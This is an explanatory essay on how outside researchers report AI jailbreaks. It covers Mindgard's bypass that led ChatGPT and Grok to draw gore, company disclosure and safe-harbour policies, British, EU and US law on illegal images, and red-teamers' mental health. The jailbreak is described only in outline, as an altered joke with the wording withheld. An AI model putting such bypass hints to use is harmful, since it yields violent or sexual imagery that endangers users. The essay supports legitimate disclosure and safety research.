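*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes to how outsiders report flaws in AI systems: a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, company programmes that accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect the people who submit them, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

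Mindgard says its request works on several companies' models, so sharing reports would have helped. At present the finder has to do this alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks anyone whose discovery affects several AI services to write to each one separately. But a shared system would put working bypasses in front of more people, and its staff would struggle to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and has proposed a framework for discussion.

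A standard form wouldn't define the boundary of a jailbreak either, but it could require the finder to report how many attempts it took. Mindgard's account doesn't include that number.

### When the finder may publish

OpenAI asks people who report a fault through its security bounty to keep it confidential until its security team authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. It isn't clear whether that target also applies to jailbreaks reported through the separate form. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it asks them to wait for written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it. Members of its biological programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's consent to publish any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed.

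Mindgard published much sooner than 90 days after reporting the failures. The BBC's story appeared at most seven weeks after Mindgard's report to OpenAI, and the post about Grok appeared 32 days after the report to Grok's maker. Mindgard said the request still worked on both products.

Publicity worked with OpenAI, which took more action after the BBC contacted it, according to Graphic Online. Publishing a flaw also warns users and lets other companies check their own products. A finder who must wait for permission to publish, with no deadline, has little leverage.

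However, people who want violent pictures also learn from a news story that a bypass exists and roughly how it works. The BBC withheld the wording, so readers couldn't simply copy it, but they still learned that the request was a slightly altered version of a popular joke, which narrows the search considerably. Such a hint is more useful when a patch leaves more variants open.

For gore, publishing after a fixed wait seems easier to justify than staying silent, because a copied bypass would do far less damage than one for biological weapons. The person who finds the bypass can publish the dates, the success rate and a general description of the weakness while withholding the prompt's wording. Readers would learn a great deal from the success rate, which would be of very little help to an attacker.

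### Promises not to sue

All three makers of the image chatbots forbid users from bypassing their guardrails, so independent testers depend on the company's goodwill. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection of this kind.

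Of the four, OpenAI makes the clearest promise to people who test jailbreaks. Its safe harbour covers research on model behaviour, even though it doesn't pay for the results, and its bounty policy takes precedence over any conflicting agreement. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks, but its safe harbour policy excludes red-teaming of its models. Under xAI's security notice, participants take part at their own risk, and the notice contains no promise not to sue.

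In January, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise for companies to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, exempt it from some restrictive terms and support researchers if someone else pursues claims against them. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so someone testing an app built on OpenAI's image model might need a promise from both the app's developer and OpenAI.

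No company can promise that the state won't prosecute. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main American hacking law. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's Ilona Cohen said this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Making a chatbot draw gore doesn't involve breaking into a computer system, so a tester might struggle to argue that it counts as security research.

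Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence. Campaigners quoted in Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) want a legal defence for researchers, and point to Portugal, which now protects good-faith security work that meets certain conditions. A prosecution just for typing a request into one's own account seems unlikely in either country, but a company's ban on jailbreaking gives a prosecutor some basis for arguing that the access was unauthorised.

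### Pictures that a tester may not keep

The pictures themselves can create a greater legal risk. Peter Garraghan of Mindgard told Axios that more testing would probably turn up "worse stuff that will trigger police at your door". A tester who doesn't specify a subject can't control what the chatbot draws, and making or keeping some of the possible images is a crime in Britain.

Under British law, a realistic AI-made image of child sexual abuse is a "pseudo-photograph", which the courts treat like a real photograph, as lawyers explain in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The law also forbids possessing extreme pornography, which includes some realistic sexual images of life-threatening violence. Creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent has been an offence since 6 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid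 Rising AI Risks*.

By contrast, possessing a bloody but non-sexual picture of an invented adult isn't generally a crime. But testers can't always get gore without sexual content. Garraghan told the BBC that ChatGPT's pictures were sometimes gory, sometimes sexualised and sometimes both.

The UK government has created a route to lawful testing for authorised testers only. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote that developers couldn't identify when safeguards failed or verify that their measures worked. He proposed a defence for authorised testers covering specified offences on child-abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The defence didn't cover gore, presumably because possessing it isn't generally an offence.

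The resulting Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the defence as a power for a minister to permit testing by relevant organisations, so it doesn't protect anyone until the minister makes regulations and authorises the tester. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, says only certain parts of the Act came into force on 29 June. The new defence may not cover an independent researcher who finds an illegal image by accident.

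Companies ask people who report a fault for enough detail to reproduce it, and a picture is the obvious evidence. If possessing the picture is illegal, saving it or emailing it to the company could be a further offence, so the finder needs legal advice before collecting more proof.

### What the work does to testers

Jim Nightingale's tears over ChatGPT's pictures fit a wider pattern. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes red-teamers who report nightmares, intrusive thoughts, guilt and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Content moderators have similar problems, but they review what other people made, while red-teamers have to imagine what a malicious user would want, persuade the system to produce it, record the result and start again. The paper cites interviews in which red-teamers felt worse about themselves as they got better at this.

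Testers may find violent images stressful even when they know the person pictured isn't real. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. Their reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, which suggests that testing pictures may be harder on people than testing written answers. The experiment didn't measure lasting harm.

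*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on how red-teaming affects people psychologically, though participants in one Anthropic study felt positive about the work. Because evidence is limited, Pendse and colleagues borrow most of their recommendations from actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, and didn't test them on red-teamers.

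The recommendations are inexpensive, though, and most seem sensible. Managers can vary each person's projects, hold discussions after difficult sessions and employ support staff who know the job. Testers can use a separate computer profile for the work and watch for their own warning signs, such as poor sleep or heavier drinking. For violent pictures, software can sort the obvious cases, so people look only at the ones it can't classify.

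Secrecy makes support harder to get, because testers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement may feel unable to talk about a bad day. Pendse and colleagues point out that such agreements may cover the bypass but not the tester's feelings about it, in which case testers from different companies could form support groups. Volunteers have less support, because they get only what the organisers choose to provide.

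### What British law asks of companies

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers gore mainly to protect children on services where users share content. If children are likely to use such a service, it must protect them from realistic depictions of serious violence and graphic depictions of serious injury. The Act has no equivalent duty to keep lawful gore away from adults.

Even this rule doesn't cover most pictures from chatbots. Mondaq reports that Ofcom, which enforces the Act, has said the Act doesn't generally cover images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet. The exceptions are pornographic images, which the service has to put behind an age check, and images that users can share with other users of the chatbot. A gory Grok picture posted on X could therefore come under the Act, while the same picture in a private ChatGPT conversation probably wouldn't, even if the user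 was 14.

To close part of this gap, the government said in February 2026 that it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill to make chatbot providers protect their users from illegal content. The Bill has since become law, and Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* discusses its measures on chatbots. But a duty about illegal content does little about gore, because most gory pictures are legal. It would apply to a violent picture that was illegal for another reason, such as being extreme pornography.

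Ofcom's newest rules similarly concentrate on finding child-abuse images and banning the adults who share them, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). The rules also require platforms to keep suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm content out of children's recommendation feeds. They would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

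### The European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act will ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The bans don't cover gore without sexual content. The Act's labelling rules for AI-made images could help someone recognise a false war photograph, but they don't limit how violent an image can be.

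In the United States, constitutional protection for speech makes a general ban on violent pictures difficult. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. The Court held that obscenity, which the government can restrict, covers sexual material, not violence. Human designers made those games, so it remains unclear how far the same protection extends to pictures made by a chatbot.

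Congress has instead acted on sexual images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The lawsuit against Grok's maker that Axios mentions also concerns sexual deepfakes. The US and Britain differ even on sexual images. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that British courts wouldn't accept an American ruling on AI-made child-abuse images.

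A violent picture can still be part of a crime in either country, for example if someone uses it to threaten a person. The sender is then responsible, but the law doesn't generally require the chatbot's maker to have blocked the picture. The only rule against most gore that an adult receives in a private conversation is the company's own.
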